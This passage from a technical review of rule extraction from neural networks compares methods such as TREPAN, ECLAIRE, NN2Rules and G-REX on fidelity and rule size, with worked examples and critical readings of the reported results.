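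A tree's measured size depends on what is counted. Craven and Shavlik counted one symbol for a single-feature test and n for an m-of-n test, so each symbol is a condition written in one of the tree's nodes.

| Data set | Internal nodes: TREPAN | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | Symbols: TREPAN | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 48.8 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 11.2 | 47.5 |
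| Protein coding | 10.0 | 155.0 | 66.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 | 455.3 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 77.3 |

TREPAN's trees had the fewest internal nodes on all four data sets. On protein coding, they had less than a fifteenth as many nodes as C4.5's trees and a little under a quarter as many symbols. On the other three data sets, they used more symbols than C4.5's, from slightly more on voting to more than twice as many on promoters. Craven and Shavlik concluded, without testing readers, that TREPAN's trees were as comprehensible as those of ordinary learners. This is a reasonable reading of the symbol counts except on promoters.

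The size comparison is also uneven, because only TREPAN had a node limit. C4.5 and ID2-of-3 pruned their trees to whatever size gave the best predictions. The experiment does not show how accurate C4.5 would have been on protein coding with 10 nodes.

### Fidelity at larger sizes

For his thesis, Craven raised the limit to 31 internal nodes and the number of inputs per node to 10,000. The networks had the same average accuracies as before on the four original data sets.

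| Data set | Fidelity, 1995 | Fidelity, 1996 | Internal nodes, 1995 | Internal nodes, 1996 | Conditions, 1995 | Conditions, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 96.0% | 11.8 | 10.7 | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 89.1% | 9.2 | 11.7 | 23.8 | 105.5 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 10.0 | 9.0 | 36.0 | 70.5 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 96.8% | 11.2 | 11.5 | 20.8 | 29.7 |

Fidelity rose on every data set and the number of nodes barely changed, but the trees contained more conditions. On promoters, fidelity rose by 3.4 points while the number of conditions more than quadrupled; C4.5's trees had only 7 conditions on that data set. The search for tests, the number of queries and the size limit all changed together, so the figures cannot show which change caused the improvement.

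The thesis added two harder tasks. The first, NETtalk, is predicting the stresses in the pronunciation of English words, and TREPAN reached 91.0% fidelity with 26.2 internal nodes. The second is diagnosing faults in telephone lines, using ensembles of 20 networks with about 10,800 weights and biases in all. TREPAN reached 89.3% fidelity on this task with 9.5 internal nodes.

Craven also measured fidelity as each tree grew. On NETtalk, fidelity rose steadily with tree size, and he attributes TREPAN's lower accuracy there than his improved version of ID2-of-3 to the node limit. On promoters and telephone faults, larger trees improved fidelity little. The promoter networks gave substantial weight to many of the 57 features, and a small tree cannot easily express such a function.

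In the same experiments he removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. Without m-of-n tests, trees with the same number of nodes had lower fidelity in most domains. On promoters, a single m-of-n test agreed with the network more often than much larger trees of single-feature tests did. Measuring tree size in nodes rather than conditions favours m-of-n tests, because one test can contain several conditions. Growing the tree level by level, instead of expanding the most promising leaf first, made almost no difference to fidelity. Best-first growth mainly gives finer control over tree size.

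Two other experiments show where a small tree and a network tend to disagree. In the first, a network predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. The tree reached nearly 80% fidelity with its first test and hardly improved after that, yet trading on its predictions gave almost the same profits and losses over time as trading on the network's. The network's predictions clustered around zero, and the tree missed many small switches between "up" and "down". In the second, a network controlled lifts in a simulated building. A tree with four internal nodes chose the same action 89% to 92% of the time. Most disagreements occurred when the network rated stopping and continuing as almost equally good, but fidelity still counts each of these as a full error.

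### What queries repair

Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, shows how a shortage of examples in the lower branches can make an ordinary tree learner split on irrelevant features. In his artificial problem, robots have six features, and a robot belongs to the target class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. C4.5 had 124 training examples and correctly split on jacket colour first. That left 95 examples across the other three colours, too few for it to find the relation between head and body. On the green branch, it then tested whether the robot wore a tie and whether it was smiling, neither of which affects the class. The tree classified 76% of all 432 possible robots correctly.

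A small network trained on the same examples classified all 432 correctly. Dancey then applied his own extraction algorithm, ExTree, which queries the network as TREPAN does but tests only one feature at each node. With 500 extra queries per node, ExTree found the comparison of head and body on every branch and reached 100% fidelity. The queries gave it enough examples to choose each test well, but it still cannot revise earlier tests.

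Queries do not always improve fidelity. When Craven ran TREPAN with only the training examples, still labelled by the network, fidelity fell on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters. It hardly changed on voting or on protein coding, which already had a large training set. On telephone faults it rose from 89.3% to over 95%. The features in that task depend strongly on one another, but TREPAN draws each one separately, so many of its queries described faults that would never occur, and the tree used its limited size to classify them.

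Craven had tried to reduce this problem by re-estimating the feature distributions at nodes where the data differed significantly from the data at nodes higher up. This made almost no difference in any of the six domains. Drawing queries uniformly, ignoring the data, was worse than the standard method on heart disease, NETtalk and telephone faults.

We can use Dancey's results on 12 real data sets to separate the effect of the queries from that of the network's labels. The averages below are calculated from his figures for each data set. Node counts include leaves, and ExTree had no fixed size limit.

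| Examples used to build the tree | Average fidelity | Average nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data with true labels | 80.5% | 36 |
| Training data with the network's labels | 86.3% | 32 |
| The same, plus an equal number of queries | 87.6% | 61 |

Most of the improvement came from the labels, and the trees became slightly smaller. The queries added 1.4 points and almost doubled the number of nodes. With four times as many queries as training examples, average fidelity reached 88.6%.

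These averages combine very different results. On Balance Scale, an artificial data set without noise, that many queries raised fidelity from 77.4% to 88.1%, but fidelity fell from 77.9% to 76.5% on Sonar and from 96.1% to 94.9% on Zoo. Dancey's explanation, which matches the telephone result, is that if features depend on one another, queries can improve the tree across all possible inputs while making it worse on those that occur in practice. On this evidence, relabelling the training data is the better choice for a reader who wants a small tree, and queries are worth adding if they raise fidelity on held-out real examples.

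### A fitted input distribution and a guarantee

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) also made fresh queries at every node, but they modelled the inputs by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training data. Each component is a cluster in which the features vary independently along bell curves. Because the clusters have different centres, the mixture can represent correlations that TREPAN's separate estimates for each feature miss.

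The tree uses only single-feature tests of the form xᵢ ≤ t, so the path to a node confines each feature to an interval from sᵢ to tᵢ. To draw a query there, the method first adjusts the weight φⱼ of each cluster j by the probability that an input from that cluster falls within all the intervals:

φⱼ × ∏ᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)]

Here μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of feature i in cluster j, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The method picks a cluster with probability proportional to its adjusted weight, then draws each feature from that cluster's normal distribution truncated to the interval. Unlike TREPAN's shortcut for m-of-n tests, this exactly reproduces the fitted distribution among inputs that reach the node.

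The algorithm uses n such queries at each node to find the split that most reduces Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes are. It weights this reduction by the share of inputs that reach the node and expands the leaf with the largest weighted reduction.

Bastani and colleagues prove that this greedy procedure converges to T*, the tree it would build with unlimited queries. For any ε and δ above zero, some finite number of queries is enough for the extracted tree to agree with T* on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the input distribution has a bounded, continuous density on a bounded range, that no two splits tie for best, and that the trees are complete down to a fixed depth.

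The guarantee covers only agreement with T* on inputs from the fitted distribution. It sets no minimum for fidelity to the original model. If T* matches the model on 80% of inputs, more queries will bring the extracted tree to about 80%. T* is also not necessarily the best tree of its size, because greedy search can choose poor splits. If the mixture fits the real data badly, the tree converges to a good summary of the model's behavior on the wrong inputs. The theorem also gives no formula for how large n must be.

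Craven had already argued for a more demanding standard, that an extraction method should return the tree with the highest fidelity among all trees up to a given size. He pointed to the T2 algorithm, which can get as close to this standard as required for trees with two levels of tests, given enough examples from the true distribution. The computation needed to extend T2 to deeper trees grows exponentially with depth, and he had no such guarantee for TREPAN.

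In practice, convergence was slow. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same model and counted how many nodes in the same position had identical tests. With 2,000 queries per node, 52% matched on average, and with 20,000, 67% did. The figures were only 22% and 25% for the comparison method, born-again trees, which draws inputs freely and discards those that do not reach the node. Trees with different tests can still make the same predictions, but someone using the tests as an explanation would want them to stay the same.

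The comparison at equal size used a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features and a control policy that kept a pole balanced on a cart. Neither model was a neural network. At every tree size tested, the new method had higher fidelity than both born-again trees and CART, a standard tree learner similar to C4.5. Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity here with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positives found.

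A wider comparison with CART included small neural networks but did not list tree sizes. The new method had higher F1 scores than CART on breast cancer (0.956 against 0.949), dermatology (0.997 against 0.964) and prostate cancer (0.842 against 0.820). The margins on breast and prostate cancer were small, and the prostate data set has only 97 patients.

The diabetes tree also revealed a pattern that a fidelity score could not have shown. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it classified those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently and might have received advice on prevention. Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern in both the random forest and the patient data, so it was not an artefact of the extraction.

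## Extracting rules from hidden layers, and exact translations

Unlike TREPAN, decompositional methods can use the hidden units, where the network may already have combined the features usefully. Suppose the class depends on whether exactly one of two features is high. Neither feature predicts the class by itself, so a greedy tree learner has no good first split, but a hidden unit that responds to the combination can provide one.

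### Substituting rules for hidden units

CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001, extracts rules from networks with one hidden layer. In *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, a master's thesis from the mid-2010s, Zilke explains CRED using a network with two hidden units, h1 and h2. Its input i0 is a number, and its input i1 is a, b or c.

1. **Describe the output by the hidden units.** CRED runs the training examples through the network and records the activations of the hidden units. C4.5 then grows a tree that predicts the class from these activations. In the example, the tree gives one rule for class 1: IF h2 > 0.5 AND h1 ≤ 0.6 THEN 1.
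2. **Describe each condition by the inputs.** C4.5 grows one tree to predict whether h2 > 0.5 and another to predict whether h1 ≤ 0.6. Three rules lead to h2 > 0.5: i0 > 0.5; i0 ≤ 0.5 AND i1 = a; and i0 ≤ 0.5 AND i1 = b. One rule leads to h1 ≤ 0.6: i0 ≤ 0.4.
3. **Substitute.** Every rule for h2 combines with every rule for h1, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 rules.
4. **Simplify.** No input satisfies both i0 > 0.5 and i0 ≤ 0.4, so one rule disappears. In the other two, i0 ≤ 0.4 makes i0 ≤ 0.5 redundant. The result is IF i0 ≤ 0.4 AND i1 = a THEN 1, and IF i0 ≤ 0.4 AND i1 = b THEN 1.

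Substitution multiplies the number of rules. If r rules describe each condition, a rule with k conditions becomes rᵏ rules. With two conditions and three rules for each, one rule becomes nine. In a deeper network, the conditions in those nine rules refer to another hidden layer, so they need substituting again. If every rule substituted in has two conditions, each of the nine has four, and the next substitution produces 9 × 3⁴ = 729 rules. One more layer brings the total to about 4.8 million before simplification.

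Zilke's method, DeepRED, extends CRED to networks with several hidden layers. It uses decision trees to describe the output in terms of the last hidden layer, then each condition in that description in terms of the layer before it, and so on back to the inputs. It then merges these descriptions one layer at a time, removing contradictory rules and redundant conditions after each merge. It leaves out hidden units that no tree tests. Even so, many networks with only two hidden layers produced more intermediate rules than Zilke could process.

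Errors can also build up, because each tree only approximates its target. A single unit can easily compute whether one input is at least as large as another, but a tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate this diagonal boundary in steps, and C4.5 may need a split for every training example.

Zilke also hand-built a network that detects whether an odd number of its eight binary inputs are on. It combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the pairs, using 20 hidden units. Working backwards through the layers breaks the problem into small pieces, but the final rules lose that structure. Changing any one input changes the class, so a valid rule has to fix all eight inputs, and an unordered set needs 128 such rules to cover the odd cases.

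One variant of DeepRED first removes inputs the network does not need. On a network that recognises handwritten zeros, reducing the input from 784 pixels to 657 left the test error at about 4.6%, but keeping only 355 raised it to 12.5%. Rules extracted after pruning describe the pruned network, so their fidelity to the original network needs to be checked separately.

### ECLAIRE: one substitution per layer

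*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the chain of substitutions. For each hidden layer separately, ECLAIRE uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5, to learn rules that predict the network's class from that layer's activations. For each of these rules, it labels every training example true if all the rule's conditions hold and false otherwise, then uses C5.0 again to learn rules that predict this label from the inputs. It gives the rules that predict "true" the original rule's class and adds them to the final set. The rules from all layers vote on each input, and a default class is used when no rule applies.

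In the CRED example, C5.0 would use the whole condition "h2 > 0.5 AND h1 ≤ 0.6" as its target, so it could find the two final rules directly. If one hidden-layer rule leads to five input rules and another to seven, the total is 12, however many conditions the hidden-layer rules have. With d hidden layers, N training examples and at most m units in any layer, ECLAIRE's running time grows no faster than dN³m, while DeepRED's can grow exponentially. Doubling the number of examples can still multiply ECLAIRE's running time by eight.

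Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested networks with two to five hidden layers on six tasks. They ran DeepRED with the newer C5.0, which improves DeepRED. As a pedagogical baseline, they trained C5.0 on the training data with the network's labels, without querying the network on extra inputs.

| Task | Baseline fidelity | Baseline rules | DeepRED fidelity | DeepRED rules | ECLAIRE fidelity | ECLAIRE rules |
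|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 53.0% | 1 | 88.1% | 9,150 | 91.4% | 87 |
| Breast cancer, MB-ER | 93.0% | 22 | 92.3% | 4,141 | 94.7% | 48 |
| Breast cancer, MB-HIST | 89.3% | 13 | 89.3% | 599 | 89.4% | 30 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 85.4% | 58 | 81.0% | 5,143 | 87.4% | 396 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 94.1% | 151 | 86.4% | 263 | 94.6% | 1,485 |
| Letters (26 classes) | 60.3% | 468 | 4.1% | 16,203 | 55.7% | 1,219 |

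ECLAIRE had higher fidelity than DeepRED on every task and fewer rules on all but MiniBooNE. DeepRED finished MiniBooNE within the six-hour limit only when C5.0 had to stop splitting early, which kept DeepRED's rule set small and inaccurate. ECLAIRE was also faster, although it could use six parallel threads. It took 4 seconds on XOR, compared with 391 for DeepRED, and 49 minutes on MiniBooNE, compared with 66.

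The number of rules DeepRED extracted also varied widely between training runs. On XOR, its standard deviation was about 16,000 over five runs, compared with 16 for ECLAIRE. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this variation to the repeated multiplication, which magnifies small differences between trees.

The comparison with the baseline is less favourable. On the two breast cancer and two particle physics tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity was 0.1 to 2.0 points higher than the baseline's, but it used two to ten times as many rules. In MB-HIST, 91.3% of the examples belong to one class, so always predicting that class might match the network about as often as any of these rule sets. On Letters, ECLAIRE did worse than the baseline until it also learned rules directly from the inputs, which raised its fidelity to 64.7% with 1,842 rules. The experiment did not match rule-set sizes, so it does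 not show that using hidden layers gives better rules at a given size. The baseline took 87 seconds on MiniBooNE.

XOR is the one task where the hidden layers made a large difference. It has ten features between 0 and 1, and the class is 1 when exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. The baseline found no useful split and gave a constant answer. ECLAIRE found the two relevant features, but its result is far from the smallest possible. Two rules with two conditions each define the true class:

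- IF x1 > 0.5 AND x2 ≤ 0.5 THEN 1
- IF x1 ≤ 0.5 AND x2 > 0.5 THEN 1

With 0 as the default, these rules are always right, so they agree with the network whenever it is right. This happened on 96.6% of test inputs, while ECLAIRE reached 91.4% with 87 rules.

Some of ECLAIRE's rules add little to its fidelity. Using only half of the training examples roughly halved the number of rules and the running time, and lowered fidelity by no more than half a point.

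### Why a ReLU network has an exact translation

DeepRED and ECLAIRE approximate the network, but networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) can also be described exactly. A ReLU computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is on) and 0 otherwise (the unit is off). For a given set of on units, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of the inputs. Each on-off pattern applies in a region of the input space with flat boundaries, and within that region one linear inequality decides between two classes.

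Take a network with two inputs and the hidden units h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), which outputs class 1 when h1 + h2 > 0.5. If x1 is larger, only h1 is on and the class depends on whether x1 − x2 > 0.5. If x2 is larger, the roles are reversed. A tree can express this exactly:

```
x1 - x2 > 0?
  yes -> x1 - x2 > 0.5?   yes -> 1,  no -> 0
  no  -> x2 - x1 > 0.5?   yes -> 1,  no -> 0
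```

For a larger network, the tree tests each unit of the first layer in turn, then each unit of the next layer. The tests already made on a branch show which earlier units are on, so the next unit's sum is again a formula in the inputs. Every input reaches a leaf labelled with the class the network gives it, so fidelity is 100%.

The difficulty is size, because each additional unit can double the number of patterns, and 16 units allow 65,536. Many patterns never occur, such as the one in the example above where both units are on. With two inputs, 16 units in one layer can divide the plane into at most 137 regions, but this limit rises steeply with more inputs.

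Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, built such trees with the EC-DT algorithm. They compared it with Extended C-Net, which learns a tree from the last hidden layer and uses the network's weights to project the tree's rules back to the inputs. EC-DT preserved the network's behaviour better, while Extended C-Net gave the most compact trees. Both produce conditions on weighted sums of features, which are harder to read than conditions on single features, such as "age is above 50". But single-feature conditions cannot exactly express the small network's diagonal boundaries, however many a tree contains.

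### NN2Rules: exact lists for categorical features

An exact rule list with ordinary conditions is possible if every feature has only a few values. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. Its first hidden unit adds 4 for red or 1 for yellow, then 1 for small or 2 for medium or big, and subtracts 5. The sum is above 0 only for red tomatoes that are medium or big. The second unit has different weights but is on for the same tomatoes. The network therefore computes IF red AND medium THEN ripe, and IF red AND big THEN ripe, with "not ripe" as the default.

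For each first-layer unit, NN2Rules finds combinations of feature values that determine whether the unit is on, regardless of the other features. To check that a unit must be on, it uses the smallest possible contribution from the remaining features. It stores the unit's linear formula with each combination. For the next layer, it intersects the combinations from the units below, adds those units' formulas weighted by their connections, and repeats the search.

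Intersecting n rules from each of p units could require checking nᵖ combinations. NN2Rules avoids this by always fixing features in the same order. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and sorting makes such pairs quick to find. However, this fixed order may split one short rule into many long ones. For example, the Adult Income data set has nine features with 108,864 possible combinations of values. If the class depended only on the last feature, which has two values, NN2Rules would produce 54,432 rules instead of one.

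Lal and Mithal tested networks with six units in the first hidden layer and three in the second. They divided numerical features into three bins before training, so the networks received only categorical inputs. They also produced a shortened list containing only the rules that matched at least one training example. Their comparison included an ordinary decision tree and a simplified TREPAN, which learned from the network's labels but made no queries. The rule counts cover only the positive class, since the negative class is the default.

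| Data set | Rules: full list | Rules: shortened list | Fidelity: shortened list | Fidelity: simplified TREPAN | Fidelity: decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% | 82.0% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% | 93.1% |

The full list has 100% fidelity on every data set, but 12,802 rules are too many for a person to understand, and this network had only nine hidden units. Listing every distinct positive example in the Adult training data would take 1,793 rules, although that list would not cover new combinations. The shortened lists are still long, and Lal and Mithal do not report the sizes of the trees, so the lists' slightly higher fidelity on three data sets does not show that they offer a better trade-off between fidelity and size.

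A small part of the full list can reproduce most of the network's answers. Lal and Mithal sorted the rules by the number of training examples they match and plotted fidelity as the list grows. After the first fifth of the rules, fidelity was highest on Adult Income, followed by Contraception, Nursery and Cars. Every rule is valid, so adding one can only correct a wrong default answer, and fidelity cannot fall as the list grows. The fidelities in the table therefore put limits on these values. On Adult Income, the shortened list is the first 4% of the full list, so the first fifth reaches at least 99.2%. On Contraception it reaches at least 95.9%. The shortened lists for Nursery and Cars contain most of the full list, so the first fifth reaches at most 98.5% on Nursery and 94.5% on Cars.

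On the Adult Income test inputs that the network got wrong, the shortened list matched the network's output in 98.2% of cases and the simplified TREPAN tree in 85.5%. On Nursery, the list matched in only 53.1% of cases and the tree in 87.5%. A rule that matches no training example can still match an unfamiliar input on which the network errs, and dropping that rule hides the error. Both did poorly on Cars, at 53.8% for the list and 38.5% for the tree, but those figures are based on only about 13 errors.

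### Describing one layer at a time

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, asked how well a short rule can describe a hidden unit in terms of the layer just below it. Their method turns each unit into a condition by choosing a threshold with information gain, and negates the conditions whose weights are negative. It sorts them by the size of their weights and tries m-of-n tests on the first condition, the first two, and so on, with every possible m. This takes about n² tests for n inputs instead of an exponential number. It keeps the test with the lowest value of

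error + β × complexity

where β sets the penalty on complexity. Error is the share of images on which the test and the unit disagree. Complexity depends on how many conditions the test would need as plain AND rules. A 3-of-4 test expands into 4 rules with 3 conditions each, or 12 conditions, and a 5-of-13 test expands into 6,435. The measure is the logarithm of this count divided by the logarithm of its maximum. For a unit with 25 inputs, the two tests score about 0.14 and 0.49, and a single condition scores 0. The brevity of the m-of-n notation earns no credit.

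For one first-layer unit in a network that classifies images of clothing, the best test went from 5-of-13 to 3-of-4 to a single condition as β rose. The paper gives the errors of these tests as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but its table of accuracies suggests that these figures are fractions, which would make the errors 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%.

The main experiment used networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. Each network had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, then a layer of 128 units and a final layer for the ten classes. In the networks trained end to end, the 128-unit layer was the hardest to describe. Its units have many inputs that each matter little but together matter a lot, so even complex tests left a substantial error. The first two layers were easier to describe, especially when their units used the hyperbolic tangent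 instead of ReLU. The hyperbolic tangent levels off at high and low values.

The final layer was the easiest in these networks. Two further networks, for clothing and for faces, gave similar results.

| Final layer | Accuracy, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0 | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.6% | 0.70 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Clothing | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |
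| Faces | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |

Accuracy here means agreement with one output unit, not fidelity to the network's choice among all classes. With ten roughly equal classes, a constant "no" would agree with each output unit about 90% of the time, so 98.7% accuracy eliminates about 87% of the remaining disagreement. The result also depends on training. When the first three layers were trained with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, no test of any complexity described the final layer accurately.

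The short search might have missed better rules. On small networks, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared the search with CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list within set limits. The tests it found were 0.7 to 3.1 points less accurate than CORELS's rule lists of similar complexity. They could not make the same check on the image networks because CORELS ran out of memory on a DNA promoter network with only 25 hidden units.

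These figures also make a full explanation look better than it would be. The tests used the network's true activations at each layer, so errors from earlier layers could not accumulate. A reader who learns that an output depends on three of 128 hidden units still has to find out what those units respond to.

### Networks trained to become formulas

Training can also restrict the network so that each unit has an exact logical meaning. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses a logic with truth values from 0 to 1, in which NOT x is 1 − x, x AND y is max(0, x + y − 1), and x OR y is min(1, x + y). A unit that limits its output to between 0 and 1 can compute these operations exactly if its weights are −1, 0 or 1. With p weights of 1 and n weights of −1, a bias of 1 − p gives AND and a bias of n gives OR, with NOT applied to the inputs that have negative weights.

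Training has to push ordinary weights towards these integers without ruining the predictions. Leandro compared three ways of doing this on six small data sets, with ten runs for each. One adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. The unit that joins the two paths has two inputs with weight 1, so a bias of −1 makes it an AND and a bias of 0 makes it an OR. On the heart disease data, the shortcuts raised the number of runs that reached integer weights from zero to nine out of ten.

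Only one real result was a formula that needed no approximation. It came from MONK-3, an artificial task about the same kind of robots as in Dancey's example. The formula rejects robots with a certain body shape or a certain jacket colour, and its accuracy was 97.2%. Leandro attributes the remaining errors to noise in the labels, but the standard definition of MONK-3 also accepts robots with a green jacket and a sword. Twelve of the 432 robots qualify only this way, which is 2.8%, the same as the formula's error rate.

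That formula describes its network perfectly, so the drawback of a short description is lower accuracy. The ten runs that included this formula averaged 71.4% accuracy. On heart disease, the three training methods averaged between 57% and 61%, about the same as calling every test patient healthy. Leandro also presents a heart disease formula with five features and 85% accuracy, but it cannot come from the ten reported runs of its training method, because they all scored 60%.

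## Evolving whole rule sets against the network

Evolutionary search is a form of global search that treats the network as a black box. It keeps a population of candidate rule sets, scores each one by how often it agrees with the network, and builds new candidates from the better ones. In *Automatic recurrent ANN rule extraction with genetic programming*, Dorado, Rabuñal and colleagues (2002) applied this method to recurrent networks using genetic programming, which evolves expressions such as formulas and decision trees. In *A New Approach to the Extraction of ANN Rules*, Rabuñal et al. (2004) proposed a version for networks of any architecture.

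### One generation on a small network

Craven's five-input network gives class 1 when x1 is true and at least two of x2, x3 and NOT x5 hold. Suppose a population holds four rule sets, A to D, each with class 0 as the default. Each rule set's score is its fidelity on the 32 possible inputs, in percentage points, minus a length penalty of 1 point per condition.

| Candidate | Rules for class 1 | Inputs matched | Conditions | Score |
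|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | IF x1 AND x2; IF x1 AND x4 AND x5 | 26 | 5 | 76.25 |
| B | IF x2 AND x3 AND x5; IF x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5 | 28 | 6 | 81.5 |
| C | IF x2 AND x3 | 24 | 2 | 73 |
| D | IF x4 | 16 | 1 | 49 |
| Child 1 | IF x1 AND x2; IF x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5 | 30 | 5 | 88.75 |
| Child 2 | IF x2 AND x3 AND x5; IF x1 AND x4 AND x5 | 21 | 6 | 59.6 |
| Child 1 after mutation | IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5; IF x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5 | 30 | 6 | 87.75 |

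Selection decides which candidates become parents. In a tournament, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher score. If it draws A with D and B with C, then A and B become parents.

Here, crossover cuts both parents after their first rule and swaps the rest, so child 1 gets A's first rule and B's second, and child 2 gets the other two. Child 1 outscores both parents because it has the more useful rule from each, while child 2 scores far below them.

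Mutation makes a small random change to some of the children. In the example, it adds NOT x5 to the first rule of child 1. This corrects two errors and introduces two others, so the score changes only by the penalty for the extra condition. The children then replace some or all of the old population, and the cycle starts again. Many algorithms copy the best candidate into the next generation unchanged, so the best score never falls.

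The mutated child can still be useful, because adding one rule, IF x1 AND x2 AND x3 THEN 1, turns it into the exact three-rule set, which scores 100 − 9 = 91. Adding, deleting or replacing one condition in child 1 lowers its score, and so does adding or deleting one rule for class 1, so a search that accepted only improvements would stop there. A population can keep both child 1 and the mutated child for a time, but it may lose the mutated child in the next tournament, so finding the exact set depends on chance.

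### Bloat

If the score ignores size, candidates tend to keep growing after their scores stop improving, which researchers call bloat. For example, a rule set might contain only the rule IF x1 AND x2 THEN 1. Adding a longer rule that contains both conditions changes no answers, because the short rule already covers every input the longer one covers. There are 26 such longer rules, since each of x3, x4 and x5 can appear, appear negated or be absent. The original set therefore has 26 equivalents with two rules, 325 with three and 2,600 with four. Random changes are more likely to lead to one of these larger sets than back to the original.

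Redundant rules also protect a candidate from harmful mutations. If mutation deletes the only rule in a set, fidelity falls to that of the constant answer. If the set also has three redundant rules, three out of four possible deletions do no harm. The children of long candidates are therefore more likely to keep their parents' score and survive selection. Even a small length penalty favours the shorter of two sets with equal fidelity, although it does not guarantee that the search will find the shorter set.

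### G-REX: fidelity minus a length penalty

Johansson, König and Niklasson introduced G-REX (Genetic Rule Extraction) in 2003. They had previously used TREPAN to predict the effect of car advertising. Its trees were more accurate than those of See5, the Windows version of C5.0, but still too complicated for decision-makers.

G-REX evolves expressions, and the user chooses which symbols they may contain. Comparisons with AND and OR produce logical rules, while comparisons with an "if" function produce decision trees. Crossover swaps parts of two expressions. König, Johansson and Niklasson (2008), in *Using Genetic Programming to Increase Rule Quality*, give the standard score, which for rule extraction becomes

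score = 100 × (inputs on which the candidate matches the network) / (all inputs) − p × length

Length is the number of symbols in the expression. A condition such as TV > 40 has three symbols, and joining it to a rule takes an AND, so each extra condition adds four. At their setting of p = 0.05, each extra condition lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points. On 100 training cases, one more match raises the score by a full point, so adding up to four conditions to match a single case still improves it. On 1,000 cases, one more match adds only 0.1 points, which is less than the penalty for one condition.

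The 2004 advertising study in *The Truth is in There* (Johansson, König and Niklasson) predicted four weeks ahead whether a car brand would have a "good week". One measure of success was "top of mind", the share of interviewees who named the brand first. A week was good if this share exceeded the 66th percentile of the training data. The inputs were spending on four groups of media and the results of earlier weeks. The study used 100 weeks for training and 50 for testing. G-REX extracted its rules from the average output of 11 small networks. The last column of the table below gives the limits on fidelity, calculated from the two accuracies as described earlier.

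| Brand | Network accuracy | C5.0 accuracy | G-REX accuracy | Possible G-REX fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | 92% | 66% | 92% | 84–100% |
| Ford | 80% | 82% | 80% | 60–100% |
| Toyota | 80% | 66% | 72% | 52–92% |
| Hyundai | 74% | 34% | 94% | 68–80% |
| Mean | 82% | 62% | 85% | |

The rules made six more correct predictions than the network over 200 test weeks, entirely because of Hyundai. On the other three brands the network averaged 84% and the rules 81%. The Hyundai rule predicted far better than its network, so it must have disagreed with the network in at least 10 of the 50 weeks, which makes it a poor description of the network. Johansson and colleagues give no fidelity figures. They presume that the rules capture the network's general behaviour because the two perform similarly, although fidelity for Toyota could be as low as 52%.

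The same study helps separate the effect of evolution from that of the networks' labels. G-REX also extracted rules from boosted C5.0 trees, a series of trees in which each concentrates on the errors of those before it. Using the same search and the same kind of rule, G-REX reached a mean accuracy on top of mind of 68% from the boosted trees and 85% from the networks, compared with 62% for a single C5.0 tree. On the second measure, the share of interviewees who named the brand at all, the figures were 73%, 84% and 70%. The gain over the single tree therefore seems to come more from the networks' labels than from the evolutionary search. Training C5.0 on those labels would have settled the question, but the study did not do this.

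G-REX can find short expressions. One rule for Toyota has four conditions, three on television spending and one on an earlier result:

IF (previous result > 10558 OR TV0 > 10596) AND TV1 > 9320 AND TV0 > 933 THEN good week

Here TV0 and TV1 are the spending in two different weeks. Without OR, the same rule becomes two rules with five conditions in total. The study does not report the average size of its rules.

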